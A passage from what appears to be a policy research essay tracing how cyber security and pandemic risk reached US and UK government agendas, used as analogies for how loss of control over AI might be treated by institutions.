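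Terrorism wasn't structurally novel, though, because the United States had suffered earlier attacks and had police and intelligence agencies that worked on it. The grants also reflected threats officials already had in mind. The hijackers had used airliners, but the rules for the two largest programmes singled out weapons of mass destruction. The anthrax letters, which arrived within weeks of the hijackings, were one reason to worry about such weapons. Still, a shock can move a lot of money quickly and send much of it to dangers institutions already know how to prepare for.

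The pandemic studies also looked at what happens to an established concern when a new one arrives, but the complaint about loss of control is mostly that an established concern stops a new one from getting started. A researcher who looked for a fall in the number of analysts working on a threat would miss this effect if the threat never had any. To detect it, researchers would have to compare institutions that were busy with familiar threats to similar institutions that weren't, and see which took up the new threat sooner.

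### From the public to officials

Worry is the least useful of these measures for judging a risk agenda, because an official can worry equally about anthrax and rogue AI and still spend the whole week on anthrax. The evidence on attention is more useful, and it shows that attention did shift from climate change to COVID-19. This evidence is more relevant to ministers than to expert teams, whose work changes much more slowly than tweets and news stories.

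Zhu distinguished individual policymakers' attention from the policy agenda they set together, and thought budgets were the best measure of that agenda. Zhu's claim that the agenda is zero-sum by definition is too strong. The homeland security grants show that it is zero-sum only while total funding is fixed, and Congress can raise the total.

The public's worries can still affect officials through elections, and this evidence suggests that voters are unlikely to stop worrying about one danger just because another appears. Politicians therefore have less of an excuse for dropping a threat than they would if the finite pool of worry hypothesis were true.

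Weber described another habit, the "single action bias", that may matter more inside institutions. People who are worried about a risk often take one step against it and then stop, apparently because that step relieves the worry. Some of Weber's evidence comes from radiologists, who often stop looking after they find one abnormality on an X-ray and so miss others. An official who has arranged tests of whether AI models can help people make bioweapons might similarly feel that the danger from AI has been dealt with. Nobody seems to have tested whether officials have this bias, but if they do, it could keep loss of control over AI off the agenda even when they have no shortage of worry, time or money.

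## How cyber threats reached government agendas

Around 1970, experts warned the US government that people could use its shared computers to get at secrets. There was then no agency for computer security, no law on it and no disaster that anyone remembered. In March 2013, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, began his annual briefing on threats to the country with cyber. The rise of cyber threats is therefore a good test of whether familiar threats keep novel ones off government agendas or help them get on.

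### A warning among specialists

A guard and a locked door protected early computers fairly well. In the 1960s machines began to serve many users at once, some of them over telephone lines, so a person without a security clearance could share a computer with someone handling classified information. In October 1967 the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, organised a task force on the problem under Willis Ware, an engineer at RAND. In its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), the task force advised against keeping classified information on a system open to outsiders unless the Pentagon could accept a significant risk of leaks.

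The Defense Science Board, the advisory panel above the task force, classified the report while conceding that it contained nothing computer experts didn't already know. The board worried that readers would mistake the report for official policy. Ware recalled in 2000 that the report stayed classified for nine years but launched computer security within the Defense Department. In 1981 the Pentagon opened a computer security centre at the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes. So the warning had an effect, though mostly among specialists.

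Privacy reached Congress much sooner than computer break-ins did. In *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls* (1970), Ware called for safeguards on personal files before data banks spread, and thought the government might have to regulate their operators. Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, after another committee under Ware had reported on the subject. By then the Watergate scandal had shown Congress how officials could abuse personal information, but there had been no comparable scandal over computer break-ins.

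### A film and a worm

In June 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether it could happen. Vessey looked into it for a week and told Reagan that the problem was "much worse than you think". According to the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), Reagan's question prompted the studies that led to a secret directive, NSDD-145, 15 months later.

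The directive *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1984) put the defence secretary in charge of securing the government's sensitive computer systems and made the head of the NSA responsible for approving the standards and equipment.

The film may have mattered less than the story suggests. A CIA cover note of September 1983, attached to a White House draft of the policy, describes the work as a rewrite of a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. A small group had begun meeting on 29 August, with a draft from the NSA. The note's author does not mention *WarGames*, but points out that adding computers greatly changed the policy's scope and that the NSA's role was controversial. Reagan's question could have prompted the rewrite or helped advance a change the NSA already wanted. Either way, computers entered national policy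 when officials added them to a framework designed for telephones and radio.

In 1986 officials used the directive to issue a policy on sensitive but unclassified information, and some members of Congress feared that a committee run by the security agencies would make too much government information secret. This fear was one reason for the Computer Security Act of 1987, as Moteff (2002) explains in *Critical Infrastructures*, a study for Congress. The act required agencies to list their computer systems and write plans to protect them. It also made a civilian standards agency, now called NIST, responsible for unclassified systems.

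The first famous incident came the next year. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), the internet then had just over 60,000 computers. Newspapers reported that the worm had infected 6,000 of them, apparently because somebody at MIT estimated that it had hit 10% of MIT's machines and others applied that figure to the whole network. A Harvard researcher thought 1,000 to 3,000 more likely, and estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million.

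The worm did no lasting damage, and university experts removed it from most sites within two days. But many users hadn't known whom to tell. DARPA responded within weeks by founding the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. GAO found that CERT had a five-person centre and more than 100 specialists on call, but no authority to order anyone to act.

GAO also doubted that existing law covered such a case, since no federal statute dealt specifically with computer viruses. Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and a jury convicted him in 1990. He appealed, arguing that the damage was accidental, but the court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to access the computers without permission. Existing law was enough in this case, partly because there was a person to prosecute.

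### From a truck bomb to the power grid

The Oklahoma City bombing did more for cyber security than any other event of the 1990s. In April 1995 a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in the city and killed 168 people. The White House then asked the Justice Department to review how well the country protected its important buildings and services. Jamie Gorelick, the deputy attorney general at the time, told Federal Times for *The wake up call* (2016) that most people expected the review to be about physical security.

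Gorelick's group then had briefings on what anyone could find on the internet, including how to disable the control systems of energy pipelines. Gorelick wrote to the cabinet that the group was broadening its scope to cover computers. The group recommended a presidential commission, but little happened at first. In the summer of 1996 Senator Sam Nunn arranged hearings on the subject, and Gorelick suggested to the White House that it might be wise to act before she had to testify. President Clinton created the commission on 15 July.

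The commission, chaired by the retired general Robert Marsh, published *Critical Foundations* (1997) that October. It had found "no evidence of an impending cyber attack" that could cripple the country's infrastructure, but it argued for acting anyway because the means of attack were spreading and defences were poor. The commissioners explained the danger by comparing it with familiar ones. They wrote that the right command sent to a power station's control computer could do as much damage as a backpack full of explosives. They also wrote that terrorists would find chemical, biological or nuclear weapons hard to get, whereas a cyber attack needed little more than a personal computer and an internet connection.

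Meanwhile, in June 1997, the military tested its own defences in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. An NSA team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban hackers, using ordinary equipment and tools from the internet. Its attacks on power grids and emergency phone lines were only a tabletop game, according to Security Magazine's *Four Days in June*, but the team did break into the computers of US Pacific Command. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) quotes the team's targeting officer, who said that the defenders were "on the run by the third day" and that his side had used only about 30% of what it had.

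Martelle found a less familiar part of the exercise in newly released documents. The organisers had also staged a ship hijacking and a hostage crisis and linked them to the hacking, so they presented commanders with a new danger alongside familiar ones.

Real intruders got into military computers in February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some officials suspected Baghdad, but the hackers turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in a briefing that the break-ins had confirmed the findings of Eligible Receiver, including the lack of an effective warning system. During the investigation, the FBI set up a centre for protecting infrastructure, according to the Social Science Research Council.

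In May 1998 Clinton signed *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (White House, 1998), which set a goal of being able to protect critical infrastructure from deliberate attack within five years. It gave each sector a lead department, such as Energy for electricity and the Treasury for banks. It expanded the FBI's centre and created a national coordinator responsible for both infrastructure protection and counter-terrorism. It made voluntary measures the default and allowed regulation only if the market failed badly. That December the Pentagon set up its first joint command for defending computer networks, which reported to the deputy defence secretary.

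Funding for protecting critical infrastructure then grew for several years, and the Bush administration estimated that it had requested $2.6 billion in 2002. It is hard to say how much went to computer security, because the figure also included fences and guards.

### War memorials and centrifuges

The attacks of September 2001 drew attention back to physical threats. Moteff writes that many people had until then treated infrastructure protection and cyber security as the same thing. After the attacks, members of Congress introduced bills on airports, nuclear plants, dams, ports and water supplies. But that October President Bush created a board for protecting information systems, so cyber threats probably stayed on the agenda with a smaller share of attention.

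In April 2007 Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial from central Tallinn. Over about three weeks, floods of junk traffic intermittently made the websites of Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries unusable. Estonian ministers blamed Russia, which denied involvement. NATO adopted its first cyber defence policy in early 2008, and seven of its members founded a cyber defence centre in Tallinn that May. Estonia had proposed the centre in 2004. This sequence fits John Kingdon's theory of policy windows, in which a proposal often exists before the problem that gets it adopted.

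A more serious break-in happened out of public view in 2008, when an infected flash drive let foreign spies into the US military's classified networks. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, called it a turning point in American cyber defence in 2010. The Pentagon ordered the creation of US Cyber Command in 2009, and the command began work in May 2010.

The next month, security researchers in Belarus discovered Stuxnet, a worm that had infected Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings, and outside analysts estimated that it wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel. Stuxnet was an example of what the Marsh commission had claimed, that a computer command could do the kind of damage explosives do. But Cyber Command was already running by then, so Stuxnet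 can't explain its creation.

Britain ranked cyber attack among its four top-tier risks in October 2010 and promised £650 million over four years for cyber security. The review that promised this money also cut the defence budget by about 8% in real terms, so tight budgets do not always favour established programmes over newer threats.

In March 2013 James Clapper, the US Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the year's assessment "leads with cyber" (*Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States*, 2013). Reuters, in *Spy agencies say cyber attacks leading threat against US*, reported that cyber had replaced terrorism at the top. Clapper's predecessor had also opened the 2010 assessment with cyber. Despite the 2013 ranking, Clapper warned that cyber work would also suffer from the automatic spending cuts Congress had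 just ordered, which took about 7% from the main intelligence programme.

### Which causes mattered

Real incidents made little difference at first. The 1988 worm was the most famous break-in of its time, but it led to only a small centre with no authority. The larger changes of 1996 to 1998 came before any cyber attack had done serious public harm. Incidents seem to have mattered more later, when they threatened banks and military secrets instead of disrupting researchers' work.

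Staged demonstrations had an advantage over real attacks because the organisers could choose the audience. The Eligible Receiver exercise embarrassed the commanders whose networks were at risk. But the new joint command came 18 months later, after the real break-ins of February 1998, so nobody can say whether the exercise alone would have been enough to bring it about.

Well-placed insiders were involved at every stage. Gorelick could write to the cabinet and Nunn could call a hearing, while a university researcher with the same worries in 1995 could have done neither. This history may overstate the insiders' role, because much of it comes from interviews with them. Insiders had also worried about cyber threats since Ware's time without moving them far up the government's agenda.

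Ware's task force wanted to keep secrets safe, which concerned the military and the intelligence agencies. In the 1990s, officials described computer security as protection for electricity, banking and water, which gave voters and the departments responsible for those services a reason to care. This reframing probably did the most to widen the agenda, helped by insiders who promoted it and by the Oklahoma City bombing, which created an opportunity to raise it. It also reflected a real change, since companies were by then running pipelines and power stations over networks that hadn't existed in 1970.

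### Waiting for Pearl Harbor

The security writer Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991. Gorelick told senators in July 1996 that they shouldn't wait for the cyber equivalent of Pearl Harbor. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, the defence secretary, used the comparison in a speech in New York and described attackers derailing trains, poisoning water supplies and shutting down the power grid.

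The comparison with 1941 gave people an event to picture and suggested that the harm would come suddenly, from a foreign enemy, in one attack that everyone would recognise. But *Clapper Places Cyber at Top of Transnational Threat List* (Garamone, 2013) reports that, five months after Panetta's speech, Clapper's analysts saw only a "remote chance" of a major attack on American infrastructure within two years. They considered foreign spies in government and company networks the more insidious danger.

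These are some of the best-known incidents that followed. The figures are official ones or estimates that officials have backed.

| Year | What happened | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Hackers took background-check records on 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel office | Espionage |
| 2015 | Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours | Sabotage |
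| 2016 | Russian military intelligence stole and leaked emails from the US Democratic Party | Influence |
| 2017 | NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine, spread worldwide and cost about $10 billion | Sabotage that spread |
| 2021 | Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier, shut its pipeline for five days | Ransomware |
| 2024 | Criminals crippled Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, and stole data on about 190 million people | Ransomware |

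The two Ukrainian attacks come closest to what Panetta described, and both took place during an armed conflict. Most of the other attacks involved theft, extortion or propaganda. In 2025 a London hospital trust said that a 2024 ransomware attack on a blood-testing company had contributed to a patient's death by causing a long wait for a test result, which is a serious harm but on a much smaller scale than a poisoned water supply.

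The analogy may have led governments to focus on the wrong threat in 2016. American officials worried a lot about hackers tampering with voting systems, and the Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the government had been poorly placed to counter Russia's interference. But officials had other reasons to hesitate, including fear of seeming to help one candidate, so the analogy is at most part of the explanation.

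Warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor also did little to get legislation through Congress. A bill on security standards for critical infrastructure failed in the Senate in August 2012, and failed again in November, a month after Panetta's speech. President Obama turned to voluntary standards instead. The petrol queues that followed the Colonial shutdown seem to have done more to persuade legislators than two decades of such warnings. The federal government imposed its first binding cyber rules on pipeline companies within weeks of the shutdown, and in 2022 Congress passed a law to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours.

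### Did officials exaggerate?

Several scholars thought officials had exaggerated the danger. Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins argued in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011) that the public had seen little evidence for the most alarming claims, and compared the situation with the run-up to the Iraq war. They worried that defence contractors and politicians gained from the alarm. For example, Mike McConnell, a former director of national intelligence, was working for a contractor that sold cyber security to the government when he wrote in 2010 that the United States was losing a cyber war. Brito and Watkins wanted officials to declassify their evidence and to distinguish between crime, spying and war.

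In *Cyber-Security and Threat Politics* (2008), the political scientist Myriam Dunn Cavelty studied how American officials had described cyber threats since the 1980s. She found that they spoke of threats to the nation's survival but adopted ordinary measures, such as sharing information with companies. The 1998 directive fits this pattern well, since it warned of attacks on critical infrastructure but favored voluntary action. By the standards of securitization theory, officials had put cyber on the security agenda without gaining the exceptional powers that usually follow such language.

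In a 2009 article that used Estonia as its main case, Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum described how speakers build scenarios in which one network failure spreads to all of society. Because no such disaster has happened, speakers compare it to historical disasters such as Pearl Harbor. Critics of threat inflation often cite Hansen and Nissenbaum, but the two deliberately avoided calling the scenarios exaggerated, since that would require knowing the true size of the threat. They were more concerned that the technical difficulty of the subject gives experts unusual authority over what everyone else should fear.

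Officials could reply that much of their evidence was secret. When Brito and Watkins wrote, the public knew little about the serious 2008 break-in to military networks. Stuxnet and the Ukrainian blackout later proved that hackers could do physical damage. The warnings may also have helped prevent the predicted catastrophe, if they led companies to improve their defences. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had spent years inside the networks of some critical infrastructure operators, apparently so they could disrupt services in a future crisis.

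The argument about prevention is hard to test, because people could use it to excuse any failed prediction. The Chinese intrusions are better evidence, but they concern an attack that hadn't happened by 2025. Judging by events up to then, the critics were right that officials had described the wrong event, though any who expected the total harm to be small were mistaken. Brito and Watkins's advice to separate crime and spying from war looks particularly good now.

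### What each view can take from this

The forty-three years between Ware's report and Clapper's briefing could be evidence that familiar threats push novel ones aside. Gorelick found it hard to convince people of the danger because they "didn't see it in their everyday lives", which is close to what the availability heuristic predicts. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the 2013 hearing, noted that the cyber threat had grown as the terrorist threat receded. She was describing the threats themselves, but analysts may also have had more time for cyber threats once they spent less time on al-Qaeda.

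However, the low rank of cyber threats in 1970 was probably about right. Few hackers could have shut down a power station then, because few power stations were on a network. According to GAO, a network database listed about 200 internet host computers in 1982, about 20,000 in early 1987 and more than 60,000 two years later. Much of the delay therefore supports the view that novel threats rank lower when they pose less danger. The view that familiar threats displace novel ones fits the mid-1990s better, when the means of attack already existed but Gorelick's group still had trouble getting a hearing.

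This history best supports the attachment view. Computer security entered national policy through a directive on telecommunications and reached the cabinet through a review prompted by a bombing. The first White House coordinator for it was also in charge of counter-terrorism. But each of these older concerns also shaped how the government and the public understood cyber threats. Putting the NSA in the lead caused a fight over secrecy that Congress had to settle, and the language of bombs and surprise attacks prepared people poorly for ransomware gangs.

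Cyber was also easier to attach than loss of control of AI would be, because spies, thieves and saboteurs had existed long before computers.

Cyber is a well-known case because it succeeded, which calls for caution in drawing lessons from it. Insiders, commissions and frightening comparisons may be just as common among threats that never got far. One of these is electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth that could disable electrical equipment over a wide area. An American test in 1962 put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 900 miles away. Congress created a commission on the threat in 2000, which warned in 2004 and 2008 that an attack could bring down the power grid and much else with it. Advocates had insiders, a demonstration and the same language of critical infrastructure that had worked for cyber, but they lacked a steady supply of real attacks.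 They got an executive order in 2019, but nothing on the scale of Cyber Command.

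## How pandemic risk reached government agendas

Pandemics are a much older threat than hacking. Spanish flu killed about 50 million people between 1918 and 1920. By the 1970s, though, many doctors and officials in rich countries thought that vaccines and antibiotics had largely dealt with infectious disease. AIDS, which doctors first recognised in 1981, showed that they were wrong.

### Emerging viruses

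In 1989 Stephen Morse, a virologist at Rockefeller University, and John LaMontagne of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) organised a conference on what Morse called emerging viruses. Morse thought that most "new" viruses already exist, usually in animals, and infect people when farming, travel or something else gives them the chance. Nobody could predict which virus would come next, so he wanted measures, such as better surveillance, that would help against many kinds of infection, as he recalls in *Viral Traffic on the Move*, an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*.

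The Nobel prizewinning geneticist Joshua Lederberg was also one of the main people behind the conference. According to a University of Pittsburgh lecture, the conference led the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, to set up a committee on the subject. The committee's report, *Emerging Infections* (Institute of Medicine, 1992), listed six causes of new outbreaks, including international travel, changes in land use and the breakdown of public health measures. It did not list deliberate attack, although the US Army's medical research command had helped pay for the study. A new Institute report in 2003 listed 13 causes, including "intent to harm".

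In 1996 President Clinton signed a directive on emerging infections, so natural outbreaks got some White House attention without concern about biological weapons. But the large increases in funding came after officials began to worry about terrorists.

### A novel and a stockpile

In Richard Preston's 1997 novel *The Cobra Event*, a terrorist releases an engineered virus in New York. The *New York Times* reported in 1998 that the book had so alarmed Clinton that he "instructed intelligence experts to evaluate its credibility" (quoted in *A Precarious 'Hot Zone'*, a law article). That April he discussed biological weapons with scientists including Lederberg (photograph in National Library of Medicine, *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation*, 1998). In May he signed a directive on terrorism with unconventional weapons. In June he asked Congress for money to improve surveillance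 and build the first civilian stockpile of antidotes and antibiotics (White House, 1998).

MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) called this an exaggerated response to a work of fiction. But as with *WarGames* and computer security, the fiction may have had less influence than the story suggests. Clinton said in his *Remarks at the National Academy of Sciences* (1999) that he had been nagging his national security adviser about the subject for most of the past six years, which means he started well before the novel came out. Real events had also given him reason to worry. A Japanese cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Iraq admitted the same year that it had made biological weapons.

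Clinton also joked that Lederberg's panel had given him experts to cite, so nobody thought he was "just reading too many novels late at night". The novel seems to have strengthened an interest he already had, and the scientists gave it credibility.

In January 1999 the White House's *Keeping America Secure for the 21st Century* (1999) described defence against chemical and biological weapons as a top national security priority. Spending was still modest. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) spent nearly $278 million on preparing for bioterrorism in fiscal year 2000, and Clinton's 2001 budget proposed $265 million, according to an HHS fact sheet (2000).

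Some of this helped with natural outbreaks. The doctors who see the first patients in an epidemic usually can't tell whether anyone released the germ on purpose, so natural and deliberate outbreaks both need good surveillance. Congress had begun to consider them together. *Senate Hearing 105-630*, held in 1998, was about "epidemics and bioterrorism", and the senator who opened it mentioned *The Hot Zone*, Preston's nonfiction book about Ebola and related viruses. The stockpile was less useful than surveillance for dealing with both kinds of outbreak, because an antibiotic that treats anthrax does nothing against a virus.

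### Dark Winter and the anthrax letters

In June 2001 several research institutes held an exercise called Dark Winter at an air force base near Washington. Sam Nunn, a retired senator who had arranged the Senate's cyber hearings five years earlier, played the president. Other former officials played the National Security Council and had to respond to a smallpox attack that began in Oklahoma City. They had about 12 million doses of vaccine, which soon began to run out. After 13 simulated days, the organisers' scenario had 16,000 cases in 25 states.

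The anthrax letters came in autumn 2001, while players from the Dark Winter exercise were still briefing officials. Doctors confirmed the first case on 4 October, more than two weeks after the first letters were posted, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. At least 30,000 people needed antibiotics as a precaution. Dark Winter showed officials what a larger attack might look like, but the five deaths from the letters probably did much more to release funding.

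Spending on the drug stockpile rose from $50 million a year to $644 million in 2002, according to Government Executive's *Efforts to prevent bioterror attacks intensify* (2002). That June, President Bush signed a law providing $4.6 billion for defences against bioterrorism, including $640 million for smallpox vaccine. Civilian biodefence received about $14.5 billion in fiscal years 2001 to 2004, and the Combating Terrorism Center puts the total since the anthrax letters of 2001 at about $60 billion.

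Fear of biological weapons brought state and local health departments more money, but it also took staff away from work on ordinary disease. In 2002 federal agencies gave the departments about $1 billion, far more than they had been getting for emergencies. In *Progress and Peril*, a study of how they used the money, Gursky attributes the increase directly to the anthrax attacks. Much of their staff's time then went to a plan to vaccinate up to 500,000 health workers against smallpox, a disease that no longer existed outside laboratories. Fewer than 40,000 of them received the vaccine, and many local departments had to take nurses off routine work such as tuberculosis control.

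Scientists made a similar argument about research in March 2005, when more than 750 of them complained in an open letter to the director of NIH that biodefence was harming the rest of microbiology. They counted about fifteen times as many grants since 2001 as in the previous five years for work on anthrax and a few other microbes that could be used as weapons, while grants for other disease-causing microbes had fallen by 27%. NIH's leaders replied that most of the biodefence money was new and that Congress would not have given it to them for anything else.

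Both could be right. New money for anthrax research might not reduce the budget for other microbes, but it could still attract researchers who would otherwise have studied them. The grant counts can't settle this, because nobody knows how many grants there would have been for work on other microbes without the anthrax letters.

The biodefence totals are also misleading. Sell and Watson (2013), who tracked this spending for years, counted programmes with other purposes if they contributed significantly to biodefence. Only about a tenth of the programmes in the 2013 budget were solely for biodefence. Much of what the government called biodefence therefore also paid for hospitals, surveillance and research that would be useful in a natural epidemic.

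Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath* reports that some critics thought the whole effort had made the country less safe. The FBI concluded that the letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before he could be tried. If the FBI was right, a programme that gave many more people access to dangerous microbes might have increased the risk of another attack.

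### SARS and the duty to report

In late 2002 a new coronavirus began to spread in southern China. It caused severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in 8,096 people and killed 774 of them before health workers stopped its spread in 2003. China's government was slow to tell other countries about the outbreak. International law gave it no clear duty to do so, because the International Health Regulations then required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

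Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) had agreed in 1995 to revise these rules but had made little progress. SARS gave them a reason to finish, and they adopted the new regulations in May 2005. Countries now have to report any event that might become an international health emergency, even if its cause is unknown. The reporting duty was close to what Morse had wanted, since it did not depend on guessing the next disease.

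Fear of weapons shaped the new regulations less than it shaped any other step in this history. Some governments didn't want WHO drawn into security disputes, so the negotiators left out an explicit reference to deliberate release and defined disease as illness "irrespective of origin or source". The regulations came with little funding, and a government that reports an outbreak still risks losing trade and tourists.

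### Bird flu and a history book

Bush read *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic, in summer 2005. Good Morning America's *George W. Bush in 2005* recounts that he gave the book to Fran Townsend, his homeland security adviser, and told her, "We need a national strategy." Bird flu in Asia probably made him more receptive. The H5N1 virus had killed about 60 people since 1997, according to the Los Angeles Times' *President Cites Flu Epidemic Risk, Suggests Role for Troops*, and scientists feared that it would begin to spread easily between humans.

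The government's poor response to Hurricane Katrina that August also mattered. Time's *Bush v Bird Flu* describes Bush, under attack over the hurricane, as eager to show how much he had been studying influenza. HHS had published a draft pandemic plan a year earlier, so this looks like another of Kingdon's policy windows, opened by concern about the virus and criticism of Bush over Katrina.

Bush launched his pandemic influenza strategy on 1 November 2005. CIDRAP's *Bush asks $7.1 billion to prepare for flu pandemic* (2005) reported that he acknowledged there was no influenza pandemic anywhere in the world, but said that, judging by history, there was "reason to be concerned". Barry testified the next day at the U.S. Senate's hearing on his $7.1 billion request, *Funding Needs for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness* (2005).

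Bush requested the pandemic influenza money as emergency funding, outside the normal budget, and Congress had provided about $6.1 billion by the middle of 2006. Influenza had its own line in the accounts, so Sell and Watson leave it out of their totals. The money was not taken from biodefence and seems simply to have added to total spending.

However, the request was much narrower than Morse's idea of general preparedness. According to the Office of Management and Budget (2005), $6.242 billion, or 88% of the total, was for stockpiling vaccines and antiviral drugs and speeding up vaccine development. Only $251 million, or 3.5%, was for detecting and containing outbreaks abroad. Some of the spending on vaccine factories would also help against other diseases, but the stockpiled influenza drugs would not.

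Competition between threats became clearer once the emergency money ran out. Officials handed out about 85 million high-grade face masks from the national stockpile during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and never replaced most of them. The *New York Times* found in 2021 that anthrax vaccines had taken nearly half of the stockpile's budget, around $500 million a year, for most of the previous decade. The vaccines' maker had lobbied hard, so fear of anthrax was not the only cause. But this is still a fairly good example of crowding out, because officials spent much of a roughly fixed budget on a threat with an established supplier, and hospitals ran short of masks in 2020.

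### The wrong pandemic

Britain also made influenza its main concern, and officials consistently ranked it as the country's most serious civil emergency risk from 2005 until the eve of COVID-19 (Hallett, 2024). In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the official COVID-19 inquiry, Hallett found that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", although many people had thought it was among the best-prepared countries in the world.

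When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, his officials told him that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3% a year and that 750,000 people might die in a "reasonable worst case". The 3% came from counting three pandemics in the twentieth century. The death toll came from supposing that half of about 60 million people would fall ill and that 2.5% of those would die:

60,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 750,000

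Officials had combined the frequency of all influenza pandemics with the severity of an extreme one. By Hallett's figures, the three pandemics killed roughly 228,000, 5,000 and 37,500 people in Britain. None came near 750,000, even allowing for the smaller population in 1918.

British officials were much less pessimistic about other new diseases. The 2017 public risk register had a separate entry for "emerging infectious diseases", the category that covered SARS, and suggested that an outbreak might make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. Britain had seen only four cases of SARS and no deaths. Officials seem to have judged how bad a large outbreak could be from a few small ones, as people on flood plains do with floods.

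This left Britain with two plans, neither of which fitted the virus that arrived in 2020.

| | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in Britain | Up to 750,000 (planned for) | Up to 100 (planned for) | More than 225,000 by June 2023 |
| Do many people without symptoms have it? | Yes | Not with SARS | Yes |
| Could officials stop it spreading? | Planners assumed not | Planners assumed so | Partly, with fast testing and isolation |
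| Main tools | Antiviral drugs, influenza vaccine | Tracing a small number of contacts | Mass testing, isolation, a new vaccine |

The influenza plan shaped what officials thought they could do about spread. People with influenza typically infect others within about three days, often before anyone knows they are ill. The government's 2011 strategy therefore assumed that a pandemic could not be stopped and concentrated on treating the sick and keeping services running. NHS Providers (2024), which represents hospital trusts, lists among the inquiry's main criticisms that officials planned for the effects of the disease and neglected ways to prevent its spread. COVID-19 usually took about five days to pass from one person to the next, which gave contact tracers a better chance of limiting its spread.

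Testing also matters less for influenza. Once the virus is widespread, doctors can usually assume that anyone with the symptoms has it, so planners had little reason to build a large testing system. Hallett found that Britain had no system it could scale up to test people, trace their contacts and isolate them. In February 2020 the national public health agency could trace contacts for only about five new cases a week. On 12 March the government stopped testing people with mild symptoms outside hospital.

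The UK's stockpiles were also planned around influenza. By 2013 the government had spent about £560 million on influenza antivirals, which did not work against COVID-19. Its store of protective equipment for health workers lacked the gowns they needed in 2020, although an advisory group had recommended in June 2019 that gowns be bought.

Hallett calls the decision to put influenza first understandable, since influenza was and remains the biggest predictable risk from any pathogen. She objects only that planners effectively excluded other pathogens. Two expert witnesses told the inquiry that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale. One of them, Jimmy Whitworth, also said that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020.

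South Korea had guessed better, partly because an outbreak in 2015 of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, had killed 38 people there. The government then changed the law so that it could approve new tests quickly, and in early 2020 it was testing and tracing on a large scale while Britain was abandoning both. South Korea had also prepared for a repeat of its last disaster, which happened to resemble the next one more closely.

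It is harder to say whether influenza crowded out coronaviruses in Britain. Without the influenza programme, officials might have worked on coronaviruses instead, or done less about pandemics of any kind. Some of the influenza work proved useful, including a draft law that became the basis for the emergency powers of 2020. But Britain wasn't well prepared for influenza either, even though it was the country's top-ranked civil emergency risk. The board that oversaw the work did not meet for a year from November 2018, as officials turned to planning for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union.

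The inquiry's evidence shows more clearly how a template can mislead people who trust it. COVID-19 was a new instance of a known kind of threat, yet an influenza plan was wrong about its spread, testing and supplies. An existing plan would probably fit a structurally novel threat, such as loss of control of AI, even less well. Hallett proposes replacing the single worst case with a range of scenarios and having outsiders challenge the government's assumptions. In its response, the UK government says it has brought more outside challenge into its risk assessment and set up a cabinet committee for resilience.

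### Panic and neglect

Health experts often describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest soon after it ends. In response to the 2014 West African Ebola epidemic, for example, the US Congress provided $5.4 billion in emergency funding, and the White House set up a team for global health security. In 2018, the White House broke up the team and gave its work to other staff.

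COVID-19 was so much worse than earlier outbreaks that it might have ended the cycle. It caused about 22 million excess deaths worldwide, by Hallett's figures. On 20 May 2025, WHO's members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as the first of its kind. But countries can't ratify it until they settle an annex on how to share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs made from them. They now aim to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

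Influenza has complicated these talks too. Countries have had a separate system for sharing influenza viruses since 2011. In September 2026, the negotiators' draft still left open whether to exclude influenza from the annex's definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

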